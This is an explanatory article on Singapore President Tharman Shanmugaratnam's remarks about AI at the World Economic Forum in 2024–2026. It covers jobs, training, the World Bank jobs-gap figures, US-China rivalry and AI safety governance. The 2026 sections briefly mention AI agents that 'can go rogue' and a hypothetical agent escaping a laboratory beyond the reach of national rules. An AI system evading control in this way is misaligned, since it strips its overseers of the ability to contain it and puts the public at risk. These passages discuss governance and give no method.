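# Tharman Shanmugaratnam's remarks on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, 2024 to 2026

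## Tharman's role at Davos and his first remarks on AI in 2024

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, whom Singaporeans refer to by his given name, Tharman, is an economist who became President of Singapore in September 2023. He spoke in January 2024, 2025 and 2026 at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum (WEF), a Swiss-based organisation that brings political and business leaders to Davos. In 2024 he mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) only as one of several fields that would need skilled people. In 2025 he described it as disrupting jobs, and in 2026 he also discussed its safety and great-power rivalry over it.

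### His offices and their limits

Tharman spent most of his career on economic policy. He studied economics at the London School of Economics and chaired the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, for more than 12 years, according to Connected to India's *Singapore President Tharman urges nations to "design taxes together with subsidies"*. He was finance minister from 2007 to 2015, and later deputy prime minister and Senior Minister. He also sits on the WEF's Board of Trustees. The Istana, the President's office, listed a meeting of that board on his schedule in *Working Visit by President Tharman Shanmugaratnam to Davos, Switzerland* (2025). He co-chairs the World Bank's advisory council on jobs with Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile.

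None of this gives him a say over Singapore's AI policy. Article 21 of the constitution requires the President to act on the Cabinet's advice except where he is granted discretion. His main discretionary powers are to stop a government from spending reserves built up by earlier governments and to block appointments to senior posts such as chief justice or chief of defence force. The Prime Minister and Cabinet make policy on nearly everything else, including AI. The 2024 programme reflected this division. On the day Tharman was to speak about water and government investment, Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, had a session called "360° on AI regulations", according to the Singapore news site Mothership. Tharman's remarks on AI reach a head of state's audience, but they are his opinions as an economist, and no ministry has to act on them.

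### The sessions and the record

The Istana publishes texts of many of his appearances, though it may edit them or print only his part of a discussion. His known Davos appearances from 2024 to 2026 are these:

- 17 January 2024, "Out of Balance with Water", a panel. The evidence for it is Mothership's advance programme, not a transcript, and there is no known remark on AI.
- 17 January 2024, "Investors of First Resort: Government Inc.", a panel. Tharman named AI. The transcript is the Istana's *Investors of First Resort* (2024).
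- 19 January 2024, "The Global Economic Outlook", a panel. Tharman mentioned AI, as press quotations show. Bloomberg published an audio recording.
- 22 January 2025, "Closing the Jobs Gap", a panel. AI came up beside a projected shortage of jobs in developing economies. The transcript is the Istana's *Closing The Jobs Gap* (2025).
- 24 January 2025, "The Global Economic Outlook", a panel. Other speakers raised AI and Tharman did not, in the Istana's *The Global Economic Outlook* (2025).
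- 21 January 2026, "Who Brokers Trust Now?", a panel. AI came up in connection with the United States and China. The transcript is the Istana's *Transcript of President Tharman Shanmugaratnam's remarks at the World Economic Forum Session* (2026).
- 21 January 2026, an interview with Ian Bremmer of the media company GZERO, on the sidelines and not part of a panel. AI was a main subject. The transcript is the Istana's *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* (2026), whose page bears the date 20 January.

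Two of the panels, one in 2024 and one in 2025, share a title. The Istana's web page for 19 January 2024 mistakenly contains its transcript of the 2025 panel, which had a different moderator and mostly different guests. Anyone relying on that page would wrongly conclude that Tharman did not discuss AI in 2024.

### Industrial policy, complements and substitutes

Much of what he said that year concerned industrial policy, meaning government action, such as subsidies, research funding or training, to build up chosen industries or capabilities. Some economists define it more broadly. Stiglitz (2025), in *Industrial Policies*, includes any intervention that affects what an economy produces, or how or where it produces it.

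Training is the part of industrial policy most directly connected to AI, and its value depends on how AI affects the people being trained. AI complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their tasks instead. The same tool can have either effect. Suppose software lets one translator do the work of two, and the price of a translation halves. Firms then need 50% more translators if clients order three times as much, but 25% fewer if clients order only one and a half times as much.

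At Davos in 2024, Gita Gopinath, then the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that 40% of the world's workers are exposed to AI (Whiting, 2024, *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*). She said about half of them would become more productive, while the rest could face lower wages or displacement. Hadi Partovi, the founder of the education group Code.org, described people losing their jobs to "somebody else who knows how to use AI". Training is an obvious remedy for them, but workers whose tasks AI takes over entirely need training that leads to different work.

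### "Investors of First Resort", 17 January 2024

According to the World Economic Forum's *Davos AM24* video page, the session was about whether governments that behave like investors draw private capital in or push it out. Tharman began with climate, water and biodiversity. He thought governments had become bolder because these problems need investment faster than markets will supply it.

AI came up when the moderator, Saadia Zahidi of the WEF, asked how a state builds the human capital for long-term bets. According to the Istana transcript, Tharman answered that nobody can bet on the specific skills that will matter in five or ten years, but that the broad fields are easier to see. He named digitisation, AI, robotisation and green energy. He said each calls for a cluster of skills, and a government "can get it roughly right" without getting it precisely right.

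He concluded that industrial policy succeeds only together with "social policies on an industrial scale". By this he meant educating everyone well and then constantly renewing their skills throughout their working lives, with both employers and the state taking part. If a government merely persuades an investor to put a factory in a town that lacks the skills to sustain it, he argued, the arrangement will become more and more expensive. In the Istana's 2025 transcript, he adds a political reason, arguing that people support an open economy only if social policy helps them rise within it, and that openness, social policy and political consent fail together.

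Tharman based his case on the experience of Singapore and several other East Asian countries, and gave no figures for it. A "roughly right" approach also seems safer for some of his four fields than for others. A training college can list the trades needed to install solar panels. AI can change which skills the other three fields require, so a course in digital skills could prepare people for tasks that software soon does. Tharman did not say in 2024 whether he expected AI to complement workers or substitute for them, but by listing it as something to train for, he in effect treated it as a complement.

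Later in the discussion Zahidi returned to crowding out, the worry that public investment displaces private investment. Tharman said the greater risk in the new industrial policies was "of crowding out other countries". He was talking about low-carbon technology. A carbon tax, he argued, makes polluting energy more expensive, so firms switch to cleaner sources and use less energy, but their costs rise. A subsidy also encourages the switch but makes energy cheaper, which gives the subsidising country's firms an advantage over those that pay the tax. Only governments with ample funds, or with credit good enough to borrow heavily, can compete in this way. He approved of one motive behind the subsidies, lowering the cost of clean technology. The other was to gain a geopolitical lead, and he called the result "in effect protectionist".

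Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, had earlier given the panel an example that complicates this view. He said China began backing batteries and solar panels around 2005. Many of the companies failed, but the expertise survived, and Chinese firms came to hold 80% of the world's solar panel market. The programme built up China's own capabilities, as Tharman recommends, but left little of the market for other countries. Tharman partly addressed this problem in his closing remarks, saying that countries should guard against unfair subsidies but adopt the best technology whichever country it comes from. He does not oppose all subsidies. The Istana transcript shows that in 2025 he favoured them for green energy, to build scale early and bring costs down.

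His example from computing was ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Suppliers in many countries contribute to the machines, each investing in the most advanced work in its own speciality. He said innovation is likely to slow once governments restrict which nations or firms can take part. The example is relevant to AI because the largest models run on such chips, but Tharman did not make the connection. He also did not address the case of a government that wants a lead over a rival and may accept slower progress for everyone, provided the rival slows more.

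Tharman acknowledged that countries want to be ahead, but said "at least 80% of their efforts" should go into developing their own capabilities rather than stopping others from catching up. The number is best read as a rule of thumb, since he did not say how to measure effort or how to count a subsidy that both builds a domestic industry and shuts out a foreign one. He gave a clearer reason in 2025, again in the Istana's text, saying that building capabilities spurs innovation through competition, while constraining others stifles it.

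Lee made the panel's most specific proposal about AI. He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, carry the culture and values of the place that makes them. American companies do not want to push Americanism, he said, but they train their models on largely American data and to American values, so every country needs its own model. In his view, private investors will not pay for one in a country of 10 million people, where the specialised chips alone might cost $100 million, so a sovereign fund should. Lee had a commercial interest in the proposal because his company builds such models, though his point about small markets does not depend on it.

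Tharman spoke after Lee and did not take up Lee's proposal, although he leads a small country of the kind Lee had in mind. His general principles partly support the idea and partly count against it. A national model would give a country a capability of its own, but in 2025 he also argued that countries do better when they specialise and reach scale in what they are good at, which is hard to reconcile with a separate model for every country. When Zahidi asked for final thoughts on innovation, Lee and the American investor Scott Sandell spoke of AI's promise, while Tharman talked about climate change.

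In *Constant replenishing of skills 'key to successful industrial policy'*, Goh (2024) reported Tharman's argument about skills for the Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. The article listed digitalisation, AI and green energy as the fields that would matter. It omitted robotisation but included his point about being "roughly right".

### "The Global Economic Outlook", 19 January 2024

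Two days later Tharman spoke about public finance on a panel with Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank, the German finance minister Christian Lindner and others. Connected to India quotes him as saying that private money should fund most of the climate transition, but about a third would have to come from governments. They could raise it through taxes or keep borrowing, but he thought the borrowing was unsustainable. Since higher taxes are unpopular, he said, finance ministers should design them together with subsidies so that ordinary people find the result fair.

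Tharman gave AI as one of the reasons the money was needed. A report by the Press Trust of India, published as Rediff Money's *Global Economy* (2024), lists "AI risks" among the issues he raised on the panel, beside ageing and climate change. A round-up of the meeting on the South African site IT-Online, apparently the WEF's own closing release, quotes him more fully. There he counts "the challenges of the AI era" among the big issues and asks how to make sure that people can cope with the technology and also gain from it. The quotation is a better guide than the news agency's paraphrase, which is loose elsewhere too. It says governments are "merely gliding" into the future, where the Straits Times reported "merrily gliding". "AI risks" might suggest dangerous systems, whereas his own words concern how societies adjust. They go a little further than the skills list of 17 January, because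 he allows that people may have to cope with AI.

Few readers would have learned of this from the news. The Straits Times' *Fiscal reforms needed to tackle global problems, says President Tharman* (2024) led with debt and taxes, and its sentence on the "big global issues" lists the climate transition, ageing societies and broken social security systems, but not AI. Cingari (2024), in *Lagarde and Lindner's economic insights at Davos*, reported for Euronews that Tharman wanted global carbon taxes and higher revenue. In that article, only Lindner mentions AI, as part of a "new normal" for the world economy.

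The editors had good reason for their choice, since Tharman's main point was about tax and he mentioned AI only in passing. Other speakers said far more about AI. Whiting wrote that barely an hour at Davos went by without a mention of it, and collected remarks on the subject from ten leaders. Tharman was not among them, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres was, warning of an "existential threat" from AI's unchecked development. *Davos 2024* (Markovitz, 2024), the WEF's summary of the week, cites Tharman only in its section on economic growth, where it mentions his call for cooperation.

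## January 2025: AI, skills and the shortage of jobs

At Davos on 22 January 2025, Tharman described AI as a danger to people who already had training and jobs. A year earlier, he had listed it among the fields that would need trained people. He was speaking on "Closing the Jobs Gap", a panel that the WEF developed with the news site Business Insider, whose editor moderated it. He began with the shortage of jobs in developing countries, then discussed education in rich and poor countries, and raised AI only when he turned to mid-career workers.

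### The figures and where they come from

According to the Istana transcript, Tharman opened by saying that 1.2 billion people in developing and emerging economies will enter the workforce over the next ten years, while those economies will produce about 400 million jobs. The difference of 800 million is the jobs gap in the panel's title. He expected these people to end up in informal work, find too few hours, or have no work at all. He thought the consequences would be social and political as well as economic, and would shape "a new international disorder".

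The numbers come from the World Bank, whose jobs council he co-chairs. When the World Bank (2024) announced the council in August 2024, it projected that 1.2 billion young people would reach working age over ten years and that there would be 420 million jobs for them, "leaving nearly 800 million without a clear path to prosperity".

A breakdown in the slides of the World Bank's *Making Labor Markets Work for the Youth* probably explains how the Bank arrived at these figures. Bank staff expect the Global South to have 1.2 billion people aged 15 to 24 in 2033, with 480 million in school, 420 million employed and 300 million inactive. All of them will have turned 15 in the preceding ten years, so the 1.2 billion can also serve as a count of people reaching working age. The 420 million employed matches the number of jobs in the council's announcement, and the students and the inactive add up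 to 780 million.

If this is the origin, "one job for every three entrants" is misleading. More than half of the 800 million would be students. The 420 million would be young people with any kind of work, including jobs that older workers had left, so the figure would not measure how many new jobs an economy creates. Many of them would also be in precarious jobs, whereas Tharman counted informal and underemployed workers among the 800 million. The group with neither work nor schooling is 300 million, a quarter of the total. The Bank acknowledged in 2024 that some of the young people would be in further education, but said they will need jobs eventually. They will, but many of them will start looking after the ten years are over.

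The World Bank's later work is more careful. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (2026) projects that, if current trends continue, almost 300 million young people in these economies will not be in work, education or training in 2035, up from about 240 million in 2025. It also cites a study of India in which the number of jobs needed by 2030 ranged from 60 million to 148 million, depending on how many people were assumed to seek work. In the Bank's *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge*, three staff members call such assumptions "unknowable" but still expect most of the 1.2 billion to need jobs eventually.

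Tharman and Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, also gave different periods. Tharman said ten years. Banga said 12 to 15 years at Davos in 2026, according to Business Today's *Job crisis to get worse* (2026), and "10 to 15 years" in a post for the Bank. Banga put the number of jobs at about 400 million each time, which is 40 million a year over ten years but only 27 million a year over 15. Ten years fits the population data better, since the Bank's figure of 1.2 billion counts the people who reach working age between 2025 and 2035.

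The 1.2 billion is a demographic projection, and none of these figures is an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The World Bank's 2026 report treats AI as another source of uncertainty about how many jobs there will be. AI may at first matter less where the jobs gap is widest, because low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of ChatGPT in mid-2025. Banga acknowledged that AI could change the outlook somewhat, but thought the Bank "unlikely to be wrong about 800 million people".

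Bloomberg's *World Bank Urges Action for Expected 800 Million Jobless Youth* (2024) makes the confusion more likely by counting everyone left over as jobless, which would include the students. The WEF's session page also gives a similar figure, 402 million, but this is the number of people worldwide who lack a job now and is unrelated to the 400 million future jobs in Tharman's remarks.

### The case for training before AI displaces people

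Tharman said that dislocation would continue and that AI is "a much more powerful driver of disruption" than earlier technologies. He would not predict whether it will displace more work than it complements. He expected "a lot of complementarity" in the short term, but said no one knows what will happen in the long term, because AI will probably become more powerful and able to take over a much broader range of human tasks.

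Given this uncertainty, he argued that countries should start developing people's skills continually now, not wait 15 or 20 years to see what happens. This would make AI less likely to become "so broadly substitutive" and more likely to complement human skills. He said countries should train people while they are in their prime and still have their jobs.

He gave no evidence for the short-term forecast, and there is little historical support for it. The World Bank's 2026 report finds that, at first, new technologies have usually eliminated more jobs than they created, and that the damage may last longer in developing economies. Tharman could answer that AI differs from earlier technologies, and the Bank expects AI's immediate effects to be milder in developing economies than in rich ones.

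Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), sat on the same panel and was less worried. In an interview at Davos with TRENDS MENA, he said that people should think of AI as augmentation and not worry too much about job losses. Like Tharman, he recommended reskilling, though he expected AI to help workers and Tharman did not know whether it would. Reskilling is a sensible precaution under either view, but its popularity at Davos is weak evidence that it works.

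### Whether training would work

Training people while they still have a job is the easiest part of the argument to defend, because they have an income while they learn and an employer who can show them which tasks are changing. The claim that their training affects whether AI complements or substitutes for them is harder to defend.

Training can help an individual keep a job. A translator who learns to check and correct a machine's output may stay employed after the machine takes over the first draft. But her training won't slow the development of software that could do the checking too. Tharman expects AI to take over more tasks with time, and he said in 2024 that nobody can bet on which specific skills will matter in five or ten years. Training protects her only if she can learn new tasks faster than AI does, which is presumably why he stressed doing it "continually".

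Some training programmes have produced large gains. In Nepal, according to the World Bank slides, vocational and life-skills training raised young people's employment outside farming by 15 to 16 percentage points and their average monthly earnings by about 72%. In Nigeria, about 72% of participants in a training and internship programme were working afterwards, compared with 21% before. The Nigerian figures are weaker evidence, because some participants would have found work anyway as they grew older. Both programmes helped people at the start of their working lives, often where basic vocational skills were scarce, so the results do not show that training can move a 45-year-old accountant into a new occupation once software can do accounting.

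Higher skills do not guarantee safety either. Earlier waves of automation often replaced routine manual work, but the World Bank warns in its 2026 report that AI may automate higher-skilled roles more easily. It cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with the 40% worldwide that Gopinath gave in 2024. Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026), a summary of the ILO's 2026 report on young workers, puts 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 in the categories where AI is most likely to replace tasks. It finds the risk concentrated in high-income countries, which have the most schooling. Exposed jobs will not necessarily be lost, however, and the Bank also considers rich countries better placed to benefit from AI. It says the long-term effect on employment will depend partly on retraining displaced workers, which supports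 Tharman's advice.

Training can improve one person's chances of finding work without raising employment across the economy. Suppose a town has 300 people looking for work and 100 vacancies. Training all 300 gives employers better staff, but 200 people still go without work unless firms expand. *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs*, a critique of the Bank's 2026 report from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes this argument about poor countries. It contends that where capital is scarce, education raises the value of each job without adding to the number of jobs. Economic growth may not add many jobs either. In developing economies, an extra percentage point of growth raises employment growth by only about 0.2 points, half as much as in advanced economies. The critique therefore recommends an auction in which firms compete for subsidies by promising the most jobs for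 the least money, with governments paying only once the jobs exist.

The experience of Singapore, Tharman's own country, suggests that skills can contribute to a jobs boom. According to the World Bank's case study of Singapore, employment grew by 4.7% a year between 2004 and 2014, while the share of working residents with a tertiary degree rose from 22% to 33%. But Singapore also had strong investment, deep financial markets and an additional million foreign workers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training. A country with few firms and little capital could offer the same training and still lack employers for the graduates.

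Training workers before AI displaces them is therefore probably worthwhile for many, particularly those who can move to work that AI does not yet do. The evidence does not establish that such training would make AI complement labour across an economy, and there is even less evidence that training alone could close the jobs gap.

### Remedies from infancy to informal work

In the Istana transcript, Tharman asked countries not only to provide mid-career training but to develop "human potential through life", beginning with a child's first year and first three years. He said that nearly all the countries in the top five to ten places of PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds' test results, have mainly public school systems, and that in those countries the public schools are also among the best. He called the rankings imperfect but concluded from them that it is possible to educate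 whole cohorts well.

He criticised universities more sharply. He said most countries, including China, India and much of the West, have expanded education after 16 on an academic model that once served a small minority, and have neglected technical skills. Graduates then cannot find the jobs they prepared for, and a generation concludes that the system has failed it. He wanted technical education to lead to the highest levels of expertise, and he rejected the idea that only a traditional university teaches breadth and soft skills. People who learn in a workplace also have to work in teams, switch between technologies and cope with surprises. People who have learned to change methods at work may also find it easier to adapt to AI. However, he did not say which technical skills would last, and a narrow technical course could become outdated sooner than a general education.

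For people who do lose their jobs, Tharman wanted governments and businesses to retrain whole communities, since new jobs often appear in a different place from the old ones. He said coal workers in the German state of Saarland had retrained for the car industry. Those in Korea had learned to work on power transmission and distribution, including for renewable energy, and those in the South African province of Mpumalanga had learned other technical skills. He gave no figures for how many found new jobs or what those jobs paid, so the examples are better evidence that governments have tried retraining than that it succeeded.

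Coal is also an easier case than AI. A government that phases out mining knows which mines will close and roughly when, and the miners live close together. AI may take over some tasks in thousands of offices at once without closing any of them, so there may be no single community to retrain and no date by which the training has to be ready.

His last remedy was for informal workers, who he said make up as much as 80% of the workforce in the developing world. He thought it unrealistic to expect all of them to get formal jobs soon, and wanted instead to narrow the gap in security between formal and informal workers. Singapore requires injury compensation for people who work through online platforms, such as delivery riders. It also requires social security contributions for younger platform workers and lets older ones opt in. Platforms can pay contributions because they handle each worker's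 income, but street hawkers have no such intermediary. Tharman hoped that technology would raise the productivity, and therefore the incomes, of hawkers, taxi drivers and delivery workers. The World Bank's 2026 report expresses similar hopes for what it calls "small AI", models that run on a phone with little internet access and can help a farmer identify a crop disease or time the use of fertiliser. AI could complement these workers' labour quite soon, provided they can get online.

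### "The Global Economic Outlook", 24 January 2025

Two days later Tharman joined Christine Lagarde, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva, BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink and the Saudi economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, for the closing economic panel. He does not mention AI in the Istana's transcript. Fink raised it as a source of electricity demand, estimating that American data centres would need 300 gigawatts within five years, up from 50 at the time. Near the end Lagarde said that "we have not discussed very much artificial intelligence", although others at Davos had talked about it all week.

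Tharman returned to the workers behind the jobs gap, this time describing them as an opportunity for richer countries. He said China's entry into world trade had held prices down for years because it brought a large and growing workforce into the global economy. Now China and the West are ageing, Europe already has severe labour shortages, and the growing workforces are in Africa and India. He asked how the world could bring them into the global economy in the same way, and suggested "a global industrial policy" that would raise productivity and keep goods cheap. The World Bank's 2026 report gives a less favourable outlook for this route. It forecasts weak trade growth and finds that governments introduced more than three times as many new trade restrictions in the past three years as in the three before the pandemic.

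When the moderator asked each speaker for one opportunity for growth in 2025, Georgieva named cutting red tape and making AI accessible to the rest of the world. Tharman chose social policy "on an industrial scale", the phrase he had used the year before, and called it the most neglected part of national strategy.

### What the press reported

Mothership's *President Tharman* (2025) led with the jobs gap and his warning of a crisis of the "social compact". It then described AI as a more powerful disruptor than earlier technologies and gave his argument for training people while they still have jobs. The article kept his cautious claim that training improves the chances of AI complementing workers, but left out his statement that no one knows whether displacement will outweigh complementarity. Without that statement, training sounds like the solution to a known problem, although he proposed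 it as a way to prepare for uncertainty.

The WEF's round-up, *6 things we learned about the future of work from leaders* (Whiting, 2025), omitted Tharman's views on AI. It opened with his jobs figures, followed by early childhood and technical education. Its material on AI and skills came from Ryan Roslansky, the chief executive of LinkedIn, who said that AI was driving much of the change in what jobs require. Singapore's government jobs portal, MyCareersFuture, later used Tharman's remarks to explain to local employers and workers why reskilling matters, although his opening figures had described a shortage of jobs in much poorer countries.

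## January 2026: AI rivalry, safety and international cooperation

In 2025 Tharman had discussed AI almost entirely in terms of workers and their training. On 21 January 2026 he spoke about it twice, on a WEF panel and in an interview recorded on the sidelines, and both times he also described it as a danger that countries would have to manage together.

### "Who Brokers Trust Now?"

The panel, moderated by Washington Post columnist Ishaan Tharoor, discussed who can persuade countries to trust one another when international institutions are losing credibility. The fullest account of the session is *Who Brokers Trust Now?* (Zhao, 2026), an essay on a Singapore property agent's blog. It lists the other speakers as Annalena Baerbock, President of the UN General Assembly; Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme; Comfort Ero of the International Crisis Group; and Chuck Robbins,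 chief executive of Cisco. The Istana published only two answers by Tharman.

Tharoor first asked what a "might-makes-right world" would mean for Singapore. In the Istana transcript, Tharman replied that the challenge is in many ways more complex than in 1945. Much of the world was then emerging from a devastating war, and a dominant power saw that building the United Nations and the international financial institutions was in its own interest. Neither condition holds today. He understood why people might conclude that things must get worse before countries rebuild, but thought it too dangerous to wait, because a decline into disorder can reinforce itself.

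Tharman said global rifts could harden into rivalry over "whole AI stacks". An AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from chips and data centres to models, applications and technical standards. He also said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, "can go rogue", and that runaway misinformation and deepfakes can undermine trust in democracy.

He did not explain how each of these would contribute to further disorder. Rival stacks could plausibly do so by making an accident easier to mistake for an attack. If American and Chinese developers stop using each other's chips, models and standards, each country has less to lose from damaging the other's systems and fewer engineers who understand them. A rogue agent could do harm without any such escalation, and it could make governments more or less willing to cooperate, depending on how they respond.

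History offers some support for the view he rejected. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into setting up a hotline and signing a partial nuclear test ban within a year, and his own example of 1945 also shows cooperation after catastrophe. But nobody would choose to repeat either event for the agreements that followed. Ian Bremmer, who interviewed Tharman that day, also warned at Davos of an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" between the United States and China, according to GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026).

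Baerbock was also worried about deepfakes, but for a different reason. She said that they are "systematically attacking women", because the overwhelming majority are pornographic and depict women (Mishra, 2026, *UN Assembly president defends multilateralism, UN Charter in Davos*). This harm is already happening to particular people, and a government can do a good deal about it through its own criminal law. Tharman's concern about democracy is harder for one country to address, since the people spreading the misinformation may live in another.

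### Plan B

Tharman's alternative to waiting was "Plan B", a set of plurilateral alliances, meaning alliances among willing countries that do not need nearly all countries to consent. He named AI safety as a shared interest that could support such an alliance, along with a liveable climate and open trade. He said that national interests will prevail, but that they overlap enough with the global good for countries to act on the overlap.

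Plan A was multilateralism, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Tharman did not want Plan B, the smaller alliances, to replace it. He wanted them to act as "pathfinders", trying out rules that the larger institutions could later adopt. Meanwhile, he wanted those institutions to reform the consensus decision-making that has stalled many of them. The Singapore-based economist Quah (2026) uses the similar term "pathfinder multilateralism" for groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. Such groups can grow because they admit newcomers who accept the existing rules.

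This is also close to government policy. In June 2025, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed that like-minded countries cooperate on specific issues and let others join later (Yew, 2025, *Multilateralism will need to evolve to become more 'flexible'*).

His evidence came from trade. He said the European Union and Mercosur, a South American bloc, had reached a trade agreement after 30 years, and he linked the new urgency to 2 April 2025, when Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The tariffs cannot explain the whole agreement, because negotiators had concluded the text in December 2024. He also said 72 countries had agreed "quite quickly" on common rules for electronic commerce. That is fewer than half of the WTO's members, which Zhao put at 166. The e-commerce talks had begun in 2019, and the United States declined to endorse the text they produced in 2024.

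A trade agreement can work well without the United States because its members still sell more to each other. AI safety is harder for a coalition of the willing, because an unsafe system built outside the group can still harm everyone in it. Suppose 70 countries require developers to prove that an agent will stay under control before they release it. The rule protects those countries from their own developers and from any foreign developer that wants to sell to them, but not from an agent that escapes from a laboratory elsewhere.

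Plurilateral rules have also drawn criticism on behalf of developing countries. Kanth (2026) criticised the idea in *Trade*, for the Third World Network, when Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged "middle powers" at Davos to pursue such rules. The same criticism could apply to Tharman's version. Countries with few AI specialists would have little influence over the first AI safety rules, and might have to accept what others had written when they joined later.

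Tharman added that international cooperation has to begin at home. He cited surveys in which people who trust others in their own society also have more faith in cooperation between countries. Zhao points to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey with a similar result. The surveys show a correlation, and a third factor such as education or secure work could explain both kinds of trust. Tharman thought good jobs were essential to trust at home, which connects his concern about workers to his concern about AI safety.

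### Competition with restraint

Tharoor then asked how Singapore could pursue flexible cooperation while caught between the United States and China. Tharman expected the two to "compete furiously in new technologies". He thought the rest of the world could benefit, provided the resulting innovations spread widely enough to bring "mass flourishing", his phrase for people across a society or the world prospering and developing their abilities. In 2024 he had worried more about competition harming other countries, warning that subsidy races crowd them out.

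Tharman wanted the two powers to show more restraint "where things can get out of control", and gave uncontrolled AI as an example. He called this "competition with restraint" and said it was in both countries' interest.

Competition makes restraint difficult. A company that spends six months testing a model before releasing it gives its rivals six months to catch up, and a government that imposes the delay on all its companies gives another country the same advantage. Both countries may prefer that everyone test carefully, but each may still cut its own testing if it doubts that the other will do the same. Besides a common interest, each side therefore needs some way of knowing what the other is doing, and Tharman did not propose one on the panel.

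### One AI race or several

He developed the argument in his interview with Bremmer for GZERO World, a US public television programme. GZERO World broadcast the conversation as *Singapore's Role in a Fragmented World* (2026), and the Istana published a version of it.

In the Istana text, Tharman said that companies and governments need to stop asking who will "win the AI race", because there are several races. One is in foundational research, and others are in applying AI in fields from healthcare to robotics and factories. Another is to spread technical standards, so that other countries adopt one's own AI stack rather than a competitor's. He thought it "most unlikely" that either the United States or China would win them all.

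If he is right, governments lose less through restraint than they fear. A country that expects to lead in some fields and trail in others can slow down a little in one of them, and will sometimes want what its rival has made, whereas a belief in a single race with a permanent winner gives it reason to accept almost any risk to come first. Tharman cited drug discovery as a field where the two rivals could spread solutions cheaply instead of developing separate stacks. In the broadcast, he added that spreading AI's productivity gains would enlarge the market for the leading AI powers.

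People who believe in a single race would answer that a lead in foundational research could carry over into the other contests, because the country with the best general models could use them to speed up its own research, design better robots and write better software. Tharman did not address this. His view is strongest where success depends on things a model cannot quickly provide, such as factories, hospital records or the trust of foreign customers.

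### Why AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons

Bremmer asked him to rank the obstacles to governing AI: the speed of the technology, the money and political influence of the companies, and distrust between Washington and Beijing. Tharman did not rank them. He said governing AI is harder than Cold War arms control for several reasons. Private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons. AI also moves "much faster than states are capable of comprehending", and algorithms and their effects are much harder to count than nuclear warheads.

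The point about counting is true, though it makes arms control sound slightly easier than it was. The first Soviet-American agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, because neither side would let the other inspect its warheads. Advanced chips and large data centres might serve as a similar visible proxy for AI, since the largest models need many of them. They are a poorer proxy than launchers, which have only one use, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. People can also copy a finished model far more easily than a missile.

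A government cannot promise restraint on behalf of private companies it does not control, so it would have to pass laws or attach conditions to contracts. But these companies have to consider customers, insurers and foreign markets, so other countries can influence them in a way they never could with the Soviet missile programme.

Tharman responded to these obstacles by proposing more limited goals. He said governments can achieve something if they are "realistic in wanting to guard only against the worst". His first example was preventing AI from controlling nuclear weapons, a goal he said both powers share. He then turned to runaway misinformation and cyber warfare. He described the bargain as ruling out the worst "while you compete over the best".

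The Istana text of the interview refers to cyber warfare "by non-state actors", while in the broadcast Tharman mentions cyber warfare and then says he does not mean "in the security domain". In both versions he seems to leave out attacks by one state on another, which makes agreement easier but excludes some of the most serious cases. States may also use criminal groups as cover, so even a ban on non-state attacks would lead to disputes over who was behind them.

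### Bremmer's objection

Early in the interview, Tharman said that the vast majority of countries believe in international law, open markets and cooperation on the new risks of AI. Bremmer replied with his main objection: "So you're saying the vast majority, but not the most powerful." He later added that many countries matter to the world economy, but far fewer matter to its security.

Tharman conceded the point, saying, "That is true, for now, yes." In the broadcast, he added that it "may not be a permanent state of affairs". He argued that most problems do not need every major power from the start, but rather a "solid core" of countries that together have enough of the world's trade, carbon emissions, expertise and technological innovation.

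This works for trade and perhaps for climate change, but by his own test it is weakest for AI. A coalition without the United States and China would lack much of the relevant expertise and most of the companies building the largest models. Tharman accepted that both countries are "absolutely critical" to security from AI-driven warfare. He argued that smaller countries can still bring the powers together, put pressure on their companies, and adopt guardrails first. He said vulnerable countries sometimes do this and "the major powers eventually come on board", but gave no example.

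The two powers took a first step in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bremmer slightly overstated the case when he called nuclear warfare the one area in which the two countries had spoken together on AI. Their officials had discussed AI risks more broadly in Geneva in May 2024, though they announced no agreement.

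The Lima statement shows that rivals can agree to rule something out, but this was about the easiest case. It was a political declaration without inspections, and neither government gives up much by promising not to let software start a nuclear war, since each would want to avoid that even if the other did not. Limits on how quickly companies develop powerful AI would require both countries to give up something they want, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept such limits.

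As an example of the role small states can play, Tharman cited the Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange, which Singapore hosted in 2025. He said it brought in hundreds of scientists, including many of the best from the United States and China, and that such meetings between the two countries are no longer easy to arrange. Bremmer asked whether Beijing or Washington had pushed back behind the scenes. Tharman said "Not at all," which Bremmer found meaningful.

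The conference led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out research problems in assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and keeping them under control once they are in use. This is useful because scientists in rival countries can work on the same problems without waiting for a treaty, but the document does not bind governments or companies. It supports Tharman's claim that a small country can convene researchers, but does not show whether their governments will follow.

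Tharman thought Europe had leverage because it is a major market for AI. The EU's AI Act relies on that leverage, because it applies to any company that puts AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market.

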